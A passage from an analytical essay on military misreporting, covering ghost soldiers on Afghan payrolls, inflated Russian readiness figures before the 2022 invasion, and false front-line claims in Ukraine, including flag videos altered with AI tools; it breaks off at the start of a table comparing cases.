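The system's reports also did not match. For April 2019, the payroll report listed 74,560 people eligible for basic pay, while the lists for the banks had 181,384 records. Defense Department officials blamed staffing changes, which could temporarily leave real soldiers without an authorised position. That could explain some of the gap, but the command paid $45.4 million for the month, more than either document supported.

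The auditors then checked 175,195 personnel records and found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, such as "X" and "000". Two records listed a birth year of 1900, and one listed 2050 as the year the person joined the force. The auditors also found 7,714 records whose identifying numbers did not appear in the biometric database. The command had paid at least $11.3 million to the people in those records.

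Many of these may have been typing errors, since someone inventing a soldier could have chosen a more plausible identity number than "X". But the errors made real fraud harder to spot. There could also have been more ghosts than faulty records, because a deserter's record could have been free of errors.

Some money also never reached real soldiers. From January to September 2020, people registered in the system earned about $354 million, but bank records showed no payment for nearly $55 million of it. The auditors also could not trace $26.8 million that the command had provided for salaries. The Defense Department suggested that trusted agents might have received that money, but had no evidence.

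The $232 million includes pay that real soldiers may have earned and could leave out ghosts whose records looked normal, so it is not an estimate of the money lost to ghost soldiers. The auditors concluded more broadly that the Defense Department did not know how many troops the ministry had. The department agreed that the strength figures were unreliable but maintained that the system had reduced corruption. It said that checking biometric records had removed more than 20,000 people from the rolls, though it did not document this.

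### Why the Americans kept paying

From 2014, the command signed annual agreements that allowed it to penalise the Afghan ministries by withholding money if they missed agreed goals, but SIGAR found that it monitored compliance poorly. Officials believed that penalties would make the Afghan forces less able to fight.

That fear was reasonable. Suppose the Americans discover the 200 ghosts in the hypothetical battalion and cut its monthly pay from $120,000 to $80,000. If the commander still takes his $33,000, the 400 real soldiers will get less than $120 each instead of $200, and some will probably desert. Defense Department officials said the $32.4 million paid for unregistered personnel might have been meant to protect morale or avoid bad publicity.

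However, withholding money worked at least once. The Afghan army adopted the pay system only after the command refused to release funds without it. The command was short of staff, and its people rotated out of Afghanistan regularly. Some officials overseeing the payroll did not know they had the right to inspect the Afghan government's main bank account.

The Afghan government depended on the people who profited, which made it politically difficult to go after them. In 2010, Afghan investigators trained by American agents had a senior official arrested for corruption. He telephoned President Hamid Karzai from his cell and was free within six hours. That September, President Barack Obama told American agencies to stop investigating high-level Afghan officials.

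The Americans also had reasons to want a high troop count. They planned to hand the war over to Afghan forces, and the Defense Department asked Congress every year for money to pay those forces. A much lower count would have made it harder to argue that the handover was on schedule. Officials therefore had little incentive to look for ghost soldiers, though this doesn't prove that anyone deliberately protected them.

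### Ghosts and the collapse of 2021

In the summer of 2021, the American government still put the strength of the Afghan army and police at around 300,000. Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister who had been in a good position to know about the payroll, estimated that only 40,000 to 50,000 troops were available, though this was not a headcount. The difference between the two numbers could include soldiers who had recently died, surrendered or gone home, so it does not measure the number of ghost soldiers.

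The police rolls give clearer evidence that the official figures no longer matched events. On 24 June, the pay system listed 111,850 police, with 96.5 percent present for duty. By 29 July, the Taliban had taken about half of Afghanistan's districts, but the system still showed 94.2 percent present. On 14 August, the day before the government fell, it listed 112,924 police, with 93.5 percent present. The number reported present had fallen by only about 2,300 in seven weeks. American officials said the system had given them their first warning of increased desertions that spring, but it badly understated what followed.

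Ghost soldiers made the forces weaker than they looked, and the wider corruption also harmed the soldiers who did exist. Soldiers who had fled the north told Fawzia Koofi, a former deputy speaker of the Afghan parliament, that men at one checkpoint had gone four days without food and six months without pay. Some of these soldiers might have stayed if their pay had arrived.

But SIGAR gave more weight to other causes of the collapse. Its interim report in May 2022 called the decision by two American presidents to withdraw troops and contractors "the single most important factor", according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2023) lists six short-term causes, beginning with the withdrawal and the sudden loss of American support. Corruption, which includes ghost soldiers, comes fifth among eight longer-term causes.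 SIGAR therefore places ghost soldiers among the weaknesses that made a collapse possible rather than the events that set it off, though the numbering within each list is not necessarily a ranking.

Afghan forces had many ghost soldiers in 2019, but senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that the forces were making progress and retaking territory that year. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, and cut them back after it signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban in February 2020. In 2021, it also withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan corps commander, said that 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters were grounded within months. Troops who relied on aircraft for ammunition and food would have struggled even if every soldier on the rolls had existed.

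Many real soldiers also stopped fighting. One intelligence officer described leaving Kunduz in a convoy of about 50 armoured vehicles, whose crews handed their weapons to civilians after learning that the government had fallen. An accurate payroll would not have kept those crews fighting, though more soldiers might have helped hold some of the places that fell earlier.

On 8 July 2021, President Joe Biden said that the United States had trained and equipped "nearly 300,000 current serving members" of the Afghan forces. He had already announced the withdrawal in April, but the figure may have led other officials to expect the Afghan government to last longer than it did.

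## Russian readiness on paper before the 2022 invasion

On 21 December 2021, nine weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu gave President Vladimir Putin a favourable report on the armed forces. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, he said that they had 91 percent of their full personnel, 95 percent of their equipment was fit for combat, and their combat capability had risen by 12.8 percent that year. The invasion plan called for Russian troops to be mopping up scattered resistance by the tenth day. Instead, they retreated from Kyiv after about five weeks, and captured documents showed that many of their battalions were badly short of soldiers.

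### Modern weapons and battalion groups

Shoigu also told the December meeting that 71.2 percent of the armed forces' weapons were modern. Putin had earlier forecast nearly 60 percent by the end of 2017 and 70 percent by 2021, according to Russian Defense Policy (2018), a specialist blog that was wary of the word "modern". Interfax's *Army received over 6,500 items of new, upgraded weaponry in 2019* (2019) gave that year's share as 68.2 percent. The figure Shoigu reported exceeded the 2021 target by about one percentage point.

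The percentage of weapons reported as modern depends on what counts as modern. For the nuclear forces, the ministry reported 89.1 percent at the end of 2021, slightly more than it had planned. Jamestown Foundation's *Year 2021 in Review* (2022) attributed this largely to new weapons that used much older technology, and noted that a new type of submarine due that year had not appeared. Scrapping the army's oldest tanks would also raise the percentage, even if the army bought no new weapons.

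Shoigu also cited the number of battalion tactical groups, which are infantry or tank battalions reinforced with artillery, air defence, engineers and supply troops. TASS's *Russian Army operates around 170 battalion tactical groups* quotes him telling a youth forum in August 2021 that Russia had 168 of them, ready to deploy within an hour of an alert.

Officially, each battalion tactical group had 700 to 900 soldiers, all of them officers or volunteers on contract, because political limits applied to sending conscripts to war. Kofman and Lee (2022) compared the number of groups with the number of contract soldiers in *Not Built for Purpose*. The official count of groups rose from 66 in 2016 to 168 in 2021. The number of contract soldiers rose only from 384,000 in 2016 to 405,000 in 2020, the last year for which the ministry gave a figure. At 700 soldiers each, the 102 new groups would have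 needed more than 71,000 people, but the armed forces had gained only 21,000 contract soldiers. The ministry could have moved soldiers from other jobs or made each group smaller.

These were all public statements, and Putin may have received franker figures in private. However, *Armies and Autocrats* argues that his control of the armed forces had driven out honest debate about defence.

### The surprise inspections

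Shoigu had begun his time as minister by looking at the army more critically. At four in the morning on 18 February 2013, duty officers received packets ordering their units to go on alert and begin exercises. According to Russian Defense Policy's *Surprise Inspection* (2013), the inspection was the largest of its kind in 20 years and covered two military districts, the airborne forces and the transport aircraft.

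The results were poor, and the ministry published them. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said that most units had earned only a C. The Siasat Daily's *Surprise check reveals problems in Russian military* reported that bad driving had delayed units on the march, particularly in one infantry brigade, and that tank crews had shot inaccurately. One base commander had to explain his problems with communications. Journalists attended Gerasimov's report, and Russian Defense Policy's *More on the Inspection* (2013) quotes a Russian military editor surprised by "the military's absolute openness".

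Russia held at least six surprise checks in 2013, including one in July with about 160,000 troops, according to The Moscow Times (2014). The results soon improved, and by June OSW (2013), a Polish research institute, considered them satisfactory. In March 2014, Shoigu said that the latest drills had gone noticeably better, though he still demanded a report on their flaws. A year later, Putin said that the results were "generally seen as positive", according to TASS (2015).

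Troops usually get better at an exercise when they repeat it, and *Russian army responds to problems seen in drills*, in Johnson's Russia List, credited the lessons of February 2013. But one of OSW's main reasons for its favourable judgement was that no senior commander had lost his job. OSW reasoned that the ministry would have had to hold someone to account for serious problems. If OSW was right, every commander had a strong incentive to keep inspectors from finding such problems.

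Russia's big annual exercises were easier to prepare for. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Zapad-2021 Exercise* (2021) describes them as "highly formalized and preplanned", with each participating unit training for months beforehand. In December 2021, Putin nevertheless cited Zapad-2021 as evidence that his troops were better trained.

The ministry had another chance to notice its weaknesses that spring, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine. Shoigu later called this build-up a readiness check, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2021).

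### Staging and theft

*Pokazukha* is a Russian word for a show put on to impress a superior or an inspector. Suppose a tank regiment has 90 tanks, of which 50 run well, and inspectors are coming to watch ten of them fire. The colonel picks the best ten, fits them with good batteries from the others and gives them his most experienced crews, who practise for two weeks on the same targets. The inspectors truthfully report that the ten tanks shot accurately, but they have learned nothing about the other 80, some of which no longer have working batteries.

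Surprise inspections should prevent inflated readiness reports, but only if commanders don't know when to expect them. If checks come several times a year, a commander can keep one company always ready for inspectors, or a friend at headquarters can call him the night before. It isn't clear how much of the improvement after 2013 came from such practices.

The battalion groups would have made it easier to stage readiness for inspectors. From 2016, each brigade or regiment had to be able to form two of them from its contract soldiers, but Kofman and Lee found that many could fill only one. An inspector who saw only that group would have overrated the whole brigade or regiment.

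Theft also leads to false records. Suppose a storekeeper sells 30 of the 100 tonnes of diesel that a regiment receives for training its drivers. To account for the missing fuel, somebody has to log exercises that never took place. On paper, the drivers have had over 40 percent more practice than they really had. An inspector who compares the fuel deliveries with the driving logs will find that they match.

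Western analysts described the Russian army as riddled with corruption, according to an AFP report in Kyiv Post about six months into the war. They gave no amounts, so it is hard to judge how many of the failures in Ukraine began with theft. *Russia's Military Failures in Ukraine*, from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, mentions corruption as one explanation experts have offered but puts more blame on the way Russia is governed, through a military-style hierarchy that distorts even the military information reaching the Kremlin.

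### Battalions without enough infantry

The best evidence of a gap between claims and reality concerns the number of soldiers. Kofman and Lee used documents that Ukraine captured and published, along with personnel lists that hackers appear to have obtained. Ukraine had a reason to publish the most embarrassing documents, but they showed similar shortages in several military districts, and in airborne and coastal defence units as well as ordinary infantry.

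The army had apparently cut the authorised strength of an infantry battalion from 461 or 539 soldiers to about 345, but many battalions had only 230 to 280. A full squad had seven soldiers, three of whom ran its armoured vehicle while the other four fought on foot. Many squads had only five or six, and some vehicles carried only the crew. Ukrainian teams with anti-tank missiles could ambush Russian forces more easily because so few infantry protected the tanks.

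One brigade sent two battalions of 310 and 226 soldiers, which became groups of 666 and 499 after the brigade added artillery and other troops. The invasion force had about 80,000 soldiers in 125 to 130 groups, an average of a little over 600 per group.

Cutting a unit's authorised strength also makes it look better manned. A battalion of 270 soldiers is at half strength if its authorised strength is 539, but at 78 percent if its authorised strength is 345. Shoigu's figure of 91 percent could still have been accurate, because it covered all the armed forces. Kofman and Lee estimated that ground units were at 70 to 90 percent strength.

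Someone senior must have approved the new authorised strength, so the General Staff should have known that the battalion groups were smaller than the public figures suggested. False reports are more likely to have hidden the further drop from 345 to 230 or 280. Kofman and Lee concluded that parts of the military were "systemically overstating readiness", and that senior leaders may not have known how bad the shortages were. Their inference from the personnel lists is reasonable, but they give no example of a commander reporting soldiers he didn't have.

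### Vehicles, radios and shells

Russian troops abandoned many armoured vehicles early in the invasion, despite Shoigu's claim that 95 percent of equipment was fit for combat. Kofman and Lee think the shortage of soldiers probably explains many of the losses, since a unit with too few people for its vehicles may have to leave some behind. The abandoned vehicles are therefore weak evidence that anyone falsified maintenance records.

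The air force and navy showed clearer signs of carelessness. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) reports that some Russian aircraft shot down over Ukraine still had protective covers on their sensors. The cruiser *Moskva* apparently had its radar switched off when Ukrainian missiles hit it in April 2022. The aircraft and the ship may well have counted as fit for combat, because the people operating them made the mistakes.

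Zabrodskyi and colleagues wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, using data from Ukraine's General Staff. Two of the four took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and they describe the study as testimony rather than scholarship because they could not publish their sources.

They also found that Russian commanders merged the remains of battered groups whose encryption keys and equipment didn't always match. Some of the army's communications failures therefore came from improvising during the war. Others were probably older, since Kofman and Lee list a lack of secure communications among the army's general weaknesses.

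Russia had plenty of ammunition. By June 2022, it was firing ten times as much artillery as Ukraine, and at the height of the fighting in the eastern Donbas it used more ammunition in two days than the whole British military had in stock. Supply convoys had trouble partly because units relied on conscripts as drivers and had too few contract soldiers to replace them. Zabrodskyi and colleagues also found that Russian weapons mostly worked well, so the modernisation programme had achieved something, though the percentages were a poor guide to the soldiers using them.

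### The security service's forecasts

Other reports dealt with how Ukrainians would react to an invasion. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, in July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, enlarged one of its sections and told it to plan the occupation of Ukraine. The section used extensive surveys, in which Ukrainians seemed politically apathetic, distrustful of their leaders and mainly worried about the economy. Russian planners assumed they could control the apathetic majority through heating, electricity and money.

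This account rests on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check the surveys. The answers may have been accurate, since someone who distrusts their president in peacetime may still fight an invading army. Zabrodskyi and colleagues don't accuse the FSB of falsifying the answers. But the same month, Putin published an essay arguing that Ukrainians viewed Russians favourably and shared a civilisation with them, so an FSB officer who predicted fierce resistance would have been contradicting him.

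The army and the security services also encouraged each other's optimism. Gerasimov's assurances about the army helped convince the security services that their plan would work, while the army told its units in their orders to expect little resistance. Gerasimov reportedly told foreign officials that he commanded the world's second most powerful army, although the source for this is also unnamed. Alexander Grinberg, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told AFP that nobody tells Putin the truth "even in private", but AFP didn't explain how he would know.

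### Whether honest reports would have changed the invasion

Decisions by senior leaders may explain more of the failure than false reports do. The army kept its units below full strength in peacetime because it assumed that the government would mobilise more soldiers before a major war. Putin attacked without mobilising them. A brigade with a full strength of 3,500 might have 2,500 soldiers in peacetime, about 30 percent of them conscripts. That left at most 1,700 to send to Ukraine. The brigade's superiors could have worked this out from honest figures. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military* (2025) similarly describes the army's performance in 2022 as a departure from how it had meant to fight.

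Secrecy made the shortages worse. Even some deputy heads of General Staff branches learned of the invasion only days in advance. Combat units received their orders hours before crossing the border, which left them almost no time to find missing drivers or repair radios.

The plan also spread the army over too many lines of advance and offered no alternative if Ukraine resisted. Zabrodskyi and colleagues considered these flaws far more damaging than the FSB's wrong forecast, but they thought a competent army could have made the plan work. Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian troops twelve to one north of Kyiv. Kofman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, called the Russian concept of operations unworkable.

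False reports could still have done harm, because the planners assigned tasks to individual battalion groups. A group of 450 soldiers could have received a task meant for 800. An officer who had exaggerated his unit's strength had little reason to correct the figure, because he didn't know anyone was about to rely on it.

Accurate figures alone would probably not have stopped the invasion. If Putin expected Ukraine to surrender quickly, he had little reason to care whether a battalion had 270 soldiers or 345. Kofman and Lee thought that he might have overestimated the army or let his political assumptions override its limits, and that some of both was most likely.

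The secrecy and the failure to mobilise are also better documented than false reporting before the war. Much of the evidence for that false reporting is general description of Russian military culture. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, called the Russian army "an army of lies". Zabrodskyi and colleagues say that superiors usually replace or threaten people who fail, so officers blame one another and hide problems for as long as they can. The evidence from the war itself is more specific. The military historian Chris Owen told AFP that Ukraine had intercepted messages in which Russian soldiers described false reports of success and further attacks that their commanders launched because of them.

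## False claims of ground held at Kupiansk and Siversk

Commanders on both sides of the war in Ukraine have reported holding towns or trenches that their troops did not hold. Such claims should be easy to disprove, because drones film the front line constantly and volunteers publish maps of it. Russian officers have made false claims anyway, and some units have staged or altered video to support them.

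Much of what outsiders know about these cases comes from Ukrainian media, which want Russian generals to look foolish, and from Russian pro-war bloggers, who often quarrel with the generals running the invasion. The two groups agree on very little, so a claim that both reject is probably false.

### Four soldiers in a cellar

Suppose a village of 100 houses lies between the two armies. Drones attack anyone who moves in the open, so neither side can keep more than a handful of soldiers there. One night, four Russians slip in and hide in a cellar. Their commander can report that he has a patrol in the village or that he has captured it, and only a capture is likely to win him a medal. If he reports a capture and the Ukrainians kill all four the next day, he has to report losing the village or hope he can take it before anyone checks.

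A Ukrainian commander has reported six men in a trench at the edge of the village, but four are dead and two have pulled back. If he admits that the trench is empty, his superior may order him to retake it, and he could lose six more men. If he keeps quiet, the unit next to him will go on believing that someone is guarding its flank.

A commander who claims the village because of four men in a cellar is inflating his report, and one who reports the trench as held after learning that it is empty is falsifying his, though either may have been honestly unsure at first.

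### Russian claims near Siversk in 2024

In the autumn of 2024, Russian commanders attacking towards Siversk, a town in the north of Ukraine's Donetsk region, reported capturing nearby settlements. Russian bloggers said the captures had never happened. On 23 November, the bloggers reported that the army had removed Colonel General Gennady Anashkin, commander of the southern group of forces, because of the false reports.

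The defence ministry did not confirm this. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Replaces Senior Commander in Eastern Ukraine*, an unnamed ministry source called Anashkin's departure a "planned rotation". The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, thought the ministry was probably trying to cover up his removal.

It is also unclear who lied. According to CNN, the bloggers said Anashkin himself had given misleading information, while ISW attributed the false reports to his subordinates. If ISW is right, he may have passed the reports on in good faith and lost his command for failing to check them.

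Rybar, one of the most prominent Russian military blogs, complained that the system had taken about two months to respond to a problem that everyone was writing about. Some bloggers blamed the false reports for heavy losses. This is plausible because commanders who think they hold a village may send the next unit straight through it, but nobody has published a count of those losses.

### The capture of Kupiansk

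Kupiansk, a railway hub in the Kharkiv region, had about 26,600 people before the war. Russia captured it early in the 2022 invasion, and Ukraine took it back that September. On 20 November 2025, Putin visited a command post where Gerasimov, still chief of the General Staff, told him that Russian troops had taken Kupiansk again. AFP's *Russia Says Captured Key City of Kupiansk as Putin Visits Army Command* (2025) quotes Colonel General Sergei Kuzovlev, commander of the western group of forces, telling Putin that his troops had "completed the liberation" of the city.

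Ukraine's General Staff immediately denied that Russia had captured Kupiansk. DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front line for the public, showed most of the city in Ukrainian hands, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine denies Russia's claim to have captured key city of Kupyansk* (2025). Russian bloggers also accused Gerasimov of misleading Putin, according to Litnarovych's *Russian War Bloggers Accuse General Staff Head Gerasimov of Misleading Putin*, published by a Ukrainian state-run outlet. Without these early objections, Kuzovlev could argue that his claim was true in November and became false only when Ukraine counterattacked in December.

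On 12 December, Zelenskyy posted a video of himself beside the bullet-riddled sign at the entrance to Kupiansk. "The reality speaks for itself," he said, according to Euronews (2025). The same day, a Ukrainian National Guard commander said that his troops had cut off the Russians in the city and that no more than 200 remained.

The video of Zelenskyy proves less than Ukrainian outlets claimed. He was on the southwestern outskirts, and UNITED24 Media's *Putin Invites Journalists to “Surrounded” Ukrainian Forces in Kupiansk*, also from a state-run outlet, put him 1.15 kilometres from Russian positions. His presence there showed that Ukraine held one way into the city, but not that it held the centre. Putin replied that Zelenskyy had been a kilometre outside Kupiansk and that Ukraine controlled no part of the city. But according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia admits Ukrainian breakthroughs in Kupiansk*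 (2025), a blogger linked to the Kremlin conceded on 24 December that Russia had lost much of its foothold west of the Oskil river.

Kuzovlev received the Gold Star, Russia's highest military honour, for capturing the city, but accounts differ on when. Euromaidan Press' *The Soviet disease plaguing both armies*, a strongly pro-Ukrainian article, dates the award to October 2025. That can't be right, because Euromaidan Press also reported that on 26 October Gerasimov was claiming only to have encircled Kupiansk. Its summary of a Financial Times investigation, *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction*, puts the medal three days before Zelenskyy's video, which would be 9 December. *Putin to award Heroes of Russia with Gold Star medals today*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, supports that date. It announced a ceremony at the Kremlin on 9 December but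 did not name Kuzovlev.

If the December date is right, Putin gave the medal 19 days after the claim, which was enough time for anyone on his staff to look at DeepState's map or the Russian blogs.

A Russian blogger who raises money for the troops said that commanders had moved forces away from Kupiansk too early because the claim led them to believe the city was secure. He also said that soldiers still fighting there lost their combat pay because the fighting had officially ended. Both allegations come from him alone, and Euromaidan Press relayed them from ISW.

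### Empty positions at Siversk in 2025

Ukraine still held Siversk when Kuzovlev received his medal, but the town fell quickly that month. Russia said it had captured Siversk on 12 December, the day of Zelenskyy's video. In *Commanders of 54th and 10th brigades removed after loss of Siversk*, Kyrylenko and Petrenko (2025) reported that one brigade commander, Colonel Oleksii Konoval, had been dismissed and that another, Colonel Volodymyr Potieshkin, who was in medical care, was likely to be.

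Three unnamed sources in Ukraine's defence forces told a Ukrainian newspaper that brigades at Kupiansk and Siversk had reported holding positions that had long stood empty. They said the corps above the brigades sent inspectors regularly, but the inspectors found nothing because the brigades kept hiding the problem. The accusation is more credible than most anonymous ones in this war, since the newspaper had little to gain from embarrassing its own country's army.

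False reports were only one reason Siversk fell. Thick fog covered the region in November and December, and the 54th Brigade could no longer kill Russian soldiers as fast as they arrived. It might kill 10 out of 15, but the other five would slip deeper into the town and dig in. Honest reports would have given the corps a chance to send help, if it had any troops to spare, or to withdraw in good order.

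The Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine’s fate hangs in the balance*, which draws on interviews with nine Ukrainian commanders, helps explain why a brigade might hide lost positions. Ruslan Mykula, a co-founder of DeepState, said officers lied "because everyone fears the order to retake lost positions". A former brigade commander said the army often investigated officers for losing ground but almost never for losing people. Another officer, Bohdan Krotevych, tried to report a destroyed position and was asked to wait a day or more. His superior's sector had already reported 25 lost positions, and the neighbouring sector only 20.

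A company commander with the callsign Veter described the harm such reports can cause. He sent four soldiers to reinforce a position that supposedly had four defenders. They found two, one of whom was too badly wounded to walk. Russian artillery later destroyed the position, and everyone there went missing, including Veter's brother.

Ukraine's General Staff denied that it punished commanders simply for losing positions and said it investigated those who concealed the losses. Even if that is true, an officer might still conceal a loss because he fears an order to counterattack more than an investigation.

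### Raising flags for the camera

People who map the war from public sources rely heavily on video. If a clip shows a soldier on a roof, they can locate him by matching the roof and the street to satellite images. A flag shows which army he belongs to. The clip is good evidence that he reached the building but poor evidence that his army controls the town, since he may have been killed within an hour.

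The Russian and Ukrainian armies both treat film as proof of success, and Ukraine gives units points for filmed strikes. Since at least September 2025, Russian commanders have taken advantage of this by sending soldiers to slip into places Russia did not hold and raise a flag in view of a drone. Russians call the practice "flag-sticking". The flag came to stand for control of a place, and soldiers risked their lives to raise it.

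Ukrainian officers have also staged a flag-raising. According to Kyrylenko and Petrenko's sources, Brigadier General Dmytro Bratishko was furious about the loss of Siversk and demanded a Ukrainian flag over some part of the town by almost any means. Ground robots, which were in short supply, carried a flag to the 54th Brigade's drone operators. The operators flew it by drone to the roof of the railway station and filmed it, so the brigade's video showed a flag that no Ukrainian soldier had placed there.

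In the same month, DeepState accused Ukraine's 425th assault regiment of publishing an altered photograph from Pokrovsk. DeepState said the original picture showed Russian soldiers with a Russian flag and that someone had replaced them with Ukrainians, according to Adevărul's *Cum îl manipulează generalii ruși pe Putin*, a Romanian summary of the Financial Times' reporting.

### ISW's count of altered videos

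With AI video tools, a unit can now film a real village from a drone and add the soldier and the flag afterwards, without sending anyone there. ISW first noticed such Russian videos on 11 June 2026. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counts at least 35 suspected cases from June to August, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. The videos featured at least ten regiments and brigades.

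ISW's analysts looked for things that could not happen in a real video, and found a soldier who was far too large for his surroundings and then vanished, and a flag that seemed to melt into a roof. They also noted mismatched shadows, and sudden cuts and zooms that left the soldier on screen too briefly for a close look. They then ran commercial detection software, which classified at least ten videos as altered, with high confidence.

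The other 25 or so therefore depend mainly on the analysts' judgement. ISW says the true number is probably higher, because the software misses alterations that a trained observer can see. A very good fake would escape both the software and the analysts, and the analysts may also have mistaken some poor-quality real footage for a fake. The rise from eight to 14 could be partly due to analysts learning what to look for. The count is best read as evidence that the practice exists and has spread to several units, rather than as a measure of how common it is.

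Checking the location used to expose many false claims, but it does not help with these videos because the village in the background is real. Some bloggers posted maps with the clips to help people confirm the place.

ISW attributes the videos to certain units and friendly bloggers, not to a centrally run programme. Some units may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met a deadline, while others may have been aiming at the public. Only videos meant for superiors would be false reports up the chain of command, and the videos don't show whom they were meant for.

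The case of the 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade suggests that the false claims were meant for superiors. The blogger Voin DV credited the brigade with capturing seven settlements more than ten kilometres beyond the Russian front line. In March 2026, before the altered videos began, a Ukrainian military observer reported that the brigade's army headquarters had investigated it and found that it had exaggerated earlier gains. The brigade had suffered heavy casualties and lost ground, which it had reason to hide.

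Russian sources have also used altered video to deny losses. On 12 August, Zelenskyy announced that a counteroffensive had liberated 26 settlements. Two days later, a Russian source posted footage of Russian soldiers supposedly still holding several of them. The software flagged scenes from six of the settlements as altered.

### Dismissals and medals

On 27 July 2026, a blogger called Divgen posted the clip with the oversized soldier, supposedly filmed on the edge of Bilyi Kolodiaz, a village in the Kharkiv region. He credited the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment with capturing the village. Three days later, a Russian channel that covers the northern group of forces claimed that the group's commander, Colonel General Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the regiment's commander and one of its battalion commanders over the video.

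Nikiforov seems to have known by then that the capture was false. But on 3 August, the defence ministry announced that Russia had liberated Bilyi Kolodiaz, according to UNIAN's *Окупанти обманюють Путіна ШІ-роликами "перемог" на фронті*, a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times' investigation. Ukraine said the Russians were still ten kilometres away. If the report of the dismissals is accurate, the army punished two officers for a false claim and then made the same claim itself, so it may have punished them for getting caught.

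The ministry published another suspicious clip in October, after commanders told Putin that they had captured Dobropillia, a more important town in the Donetsk region. In the clip, a soldier waves a Russian flag from a damaged building, and the flag suddenly flips as if attached to the pole by the opposite edge. McHardy (2026) reports in *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* that Ruslan Leviev, who heads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, ruled out video compression or a camera fault as the cause. Nobody has established who altered the clip. Ukrainian troops still held positions in the town nearly three weeks after the claim.

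Euromaidan Press argues that Ukraine dismisses officers caught lying about the front, while Russia dismisses expendable commanders such as Anashkin but spares the top officials who mislead Putin. The two Ukrainian brigade commanders lost their posts only after the town had fallen. The reported dismissals in the 127th Regiment fit the account of Russia, since both officers were far below the top. The Ukrainian outlet Vilne Radio's *Росіяни використовували ШІ-відео для демонстрації захоплення Добропілля* (2026) adds that Russia removed three generals that year who had reported successes at Dobropillia, though it does not say the reports were the reason.

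Ukraine's commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, has publicly admitted receiving false reports from the front. By contrast, General Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, remained in his post after continuing into January 2026 to repeat the false claim that his forces held Kupiansk.

### Maps and bloggers as a check

Syrskyi said in an interview that he compares reports from the front with other sources, including drone units, foreign partners and DeepState. *CinC Syrskyi on communication at front*, from the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, quotes him as saying that DeepState "also makes mistakes" but often helps reveal that a position is in danger. Mykula told The Kyiv Independent that some soldiers had written to say they learned from DeepState's map, and not from their own command, that a neighbouring unit had moved.

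DeepState is Ukrainian and sides with Ukraine, but it doesn't depend on the brigade commanders whose claims it checks, and it has contradicted both armies. Its main weakness is that it needs evidence from the front, much of it the kind of video that units have learned to stage.

Russia has no comparable public map that its generals admit to using, so its bloggers serve some of the same purpose. They have friends in the units and often learn quickly that a claim is false. Rybar mocked "Schrödinger's Kupiansk" and wrote that soldiers would die for territory taken "on credit". But two other bloggers, Divgen and Voin DV, spread the altered videos. Bloggers who depend on a unit for footage have good reason not to question what it sends them.

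### "Beautiful reports"

Russian bloggers call an inflated account of success a "beautiful report". They used the phrase for Gerasimov's claims about Kupiansk in January 2026, and in September several blamed beautiful reports for Ukrainian advances near the town of Lyman. On 14 November, a prominent blogger explained how he thought the system worked, and ISW summarised his account the next day. *GENERALI LAGALI PUTINA, A ON SADA OBMANJUJE AMERIKANCE!*, in the Serbian tabloid Kurir, identifies the blogger as Yuri Kotenok.

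He said commanders present a limited attack or a scouting raid as the capture of a whole settlement because the high command promotes officers who report success. Each level of command then exaggerates the report a little more. Officials have announced the capture of the same settlements several times without mentioning the Ukrainian counterattacks in between, according to NV's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026), a Ukrainian account of ISW's summary.

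A person familiar with Putin's thinking gave the Financial Times a slightly different explanation. A soldier tells his colonel that he has taken a settlement, the colonel tells a general, and the news travels up to Putin. "By the time they're done reporting they've already retreated," the person said. In that version, the soldier's report could be true when he makes it, and his superiors are misinformed only because nobody corrects it after the retreat. Headquarters then orders troops to attack the next village from a settlement they have already left.

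Putin said in October 2026 that Russia had taken about 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year. Kurir cites independent estimates of a net gain of about 144.5 square kilometres from January to September. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a net gain subtracts the land that Ukraine took back. ISW estimated that Ukraine had retaken about 627 square kilometres in one part of the front by mid-August. Adding that back brings Russia's total to roughly 770 square kilometres. Other Ukrainian counterattacks would raise it further, but they would have had to retake about 5,700 more to account for Putin's figure.

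Putin may not believe the figure himself. He said on 1 September that his picture of the front was "quite objective", but exaggerated gains are also useful to him. ISW thinks he and Gerasimov used "beautiful reports" to press for territory at talks with the United States and Ukraine in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. It also thinks senior commanders probably have a badly distorted view of the front. Putin may be exploiting false reports without knowing how false they are, and their usefulness in negotiations would give him less reason to check.

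## Why subordinates misreport: what the cases have in common

Other leaders besides Putin have benefited from false reports that they could have checked. American presidents wanted signs of progress in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and Japan's leaders badly wanted a victory in 1944. In a thesis on how armies measured performance in Vietnam and later wars, Larsen argues that politicians have used such measurements to show the public that a war is going well, and that military commands have used them to keep politicians from interfering. Favorable numbers can serve both purposes even when they are inaccurate.

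### Nine cases compared

| Case | What superiors rewarded | Who could check | Kinds of misreporting | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air claims, Second World War | Aircraft shot down, ships sunk, targets hit | Intelligence officers in the same air force; Butt, from outside Bomber Command | Mostly honest error, some inflation | Photographs, reconnaissance and enemy loss records |
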